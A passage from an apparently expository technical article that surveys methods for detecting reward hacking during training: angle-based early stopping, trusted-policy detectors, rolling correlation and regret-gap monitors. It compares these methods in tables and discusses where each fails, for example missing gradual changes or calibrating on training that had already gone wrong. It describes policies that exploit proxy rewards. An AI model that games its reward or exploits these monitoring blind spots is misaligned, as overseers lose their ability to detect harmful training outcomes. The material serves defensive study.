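Suppose the next training step moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The developer can work out φ, because the proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to its cosine. The step could then be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward's direction, and a step at more than 90° lowers the true reward. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which φ + θ exceeds 90°. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem has it right.)

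In the earlier example of an agent dividing its time among three activities, the two directions are about 50° apart. The agent first moves straight along the proxy's direction, so φ is 0° and the rule lets it continue. When it reaches the wall, φ jumps to 83° and the rule stops it. The true reward ends at its peak of 5.3 instead of falling to 3.0, which is below its starting value of 4.0.

The rule can also stop an agent that should have continued. With the second proxy in that example, the angle between the directions is 37°, and φ at the wall is again 83°. The agent stops with a true reward of 5.7, although moving along the wall would have raised it to 8, the best possible result. Even a developer who knew the exact angle would have had to stop the agent there, because the rule allows this step only if θ is at most about 7°. But if a developer had wrongly set θ that low for the first proxy,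 the rule would not have stopped the agent, which would have ended with a true reward of 3.0.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most runs had no decline to prevent, and the declines were small on average, so the rule probably lost more reward than it preserved. The researchers recommend it for cases where avoiding a decline is essential. The developer still needs some information about the true reward to set θ. The researchers suggest estimating θ from expert judgments or from the data used to learn the reward.

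### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors need a *trusted policy*, one that people have checked and found acceptable. As the new policy runs, the detectors compare its action probabilities at regular intervals with those of the trusted policy in the same situation, and flag any large difference.

The researchers tested the detectors on 74 policies for the traffic and pandemic tasks. One of the researchers had labeled 38 of these policies problematic and the rest acceptable. The table shows how often each detector gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

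| Flaw in the proxy | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 81% | 76% |
| Highway merge, only part of the road | 75% | 57% |
| Highway merge, average speed | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 60% | 88% |

Neither detector was reliable. The detector using the average difference performed close to chance on the average-speed proxy, which had caused one of the clearest abrupt drops. The detector using the range did better there and in the pandemic task, perhaps because averaging hides brief but important departures from normal behavior. A developer would have to choose between them without knowing which kind of failure to expect. The figures also come from few cases, and the 81% in the first row is based on 21 pairs of policies.

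These detectors measure difference rather than harm, so they may also flag a policy that has improved. Because they compare actions in the same situation, they can miss small changes that add up, like the slightly lower insulin doses in the diabetes task. The labels are also limited because the researcher judged each policy against the others, so a policy labeled "problematic" was not necessarily worse than the starting point.

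### Watching the correlation during training

Sahoo and Shenk propose two measures for monitoring training, which they calculated afterward for their legal model. The first is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of 128 scores. They expect it to be near 1 in a healthy run and to drift toward zero or below as the proxy fails. In their run it stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.02. An alarm for a falling correlation would not have helped, because the two rewards were essentially uncorrelated from the start, which a check before training could have revealed.

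The monitor also used the score that gives 0 for no answer, and the model's loss on that score was small. Someone who has true scores for every training output would do better to plot the average score or train on the scores.

The second measure, the *regret gap*, is the rise in the proxy minus a multiple of the rise in the true reward. Sahoo and Shenk calibrate that multiple on the first 10% of training, when they assume the two rewards move together. That period covers about 48 steps, but accuracy was already falling by step 30, so the harm began before calibration ended. If the two rewards move in opposite directions during calibration, the multiple is negative, and further losses of true reward then shrink the gap.

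Two other signs in this run were easier to check because they don't require knowing the correct answer, though a developer has to think of tracking them. The share of responses with a yes or no collapsed, and the average length rose from 136 tokens to nearly the limit of 256. Sahoo and Shenk's own score for lawyerly style was less useful because it depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded. The score was already 0.84 out of 1 before training and could rise only to 0.98.

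### Abrupt drops and immediate declines

The methods differ in what they need and in which failures they could catch.

| Method | What it needs | Abrupt drop | Immediate decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | True scores for reference outputs | Yes, if r is accurate | Yes, if r is accurate |
| HedgeTune | True scores for reference outputs | Only when choosing among reference outputs | Yes |
| Early stopping | A limit on the angle | Yes, if the limit is correct | Yes, if the limit is correct |
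| Trusted-policy detectors | A trusted policy | Sometimes | Probably not at first |
| Rolling correlation | True scores throughout training | Only once it has begun | Only if the developer expects a positive value |

Distance from the reference policy gives little warning of an immediate decline, because the policy has hardly moved when the harm begins. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, accuracy had fallen 17 points by step 45, when the logged KL divergence was only 0.007. If that figure covered whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would have limited the fall since step 15 to about eight points, so it is probably an average per token. A developer who read it as the divergence of a whole answer would have underestimated how far the model had moved.

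An abrupt drop is easier to catch with the lower bound, because the new behavior is usually rare under the reference policy. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a highway ramp, so an agent that does this has a very large χ². But the sharp drops in Pan and colleagues' experiments appeared between networks of different sizes, each trained separately. Monitoring a smaller network's training run would not have revealed them, so a developer who switches to a larger network has to test it against the starting point again.
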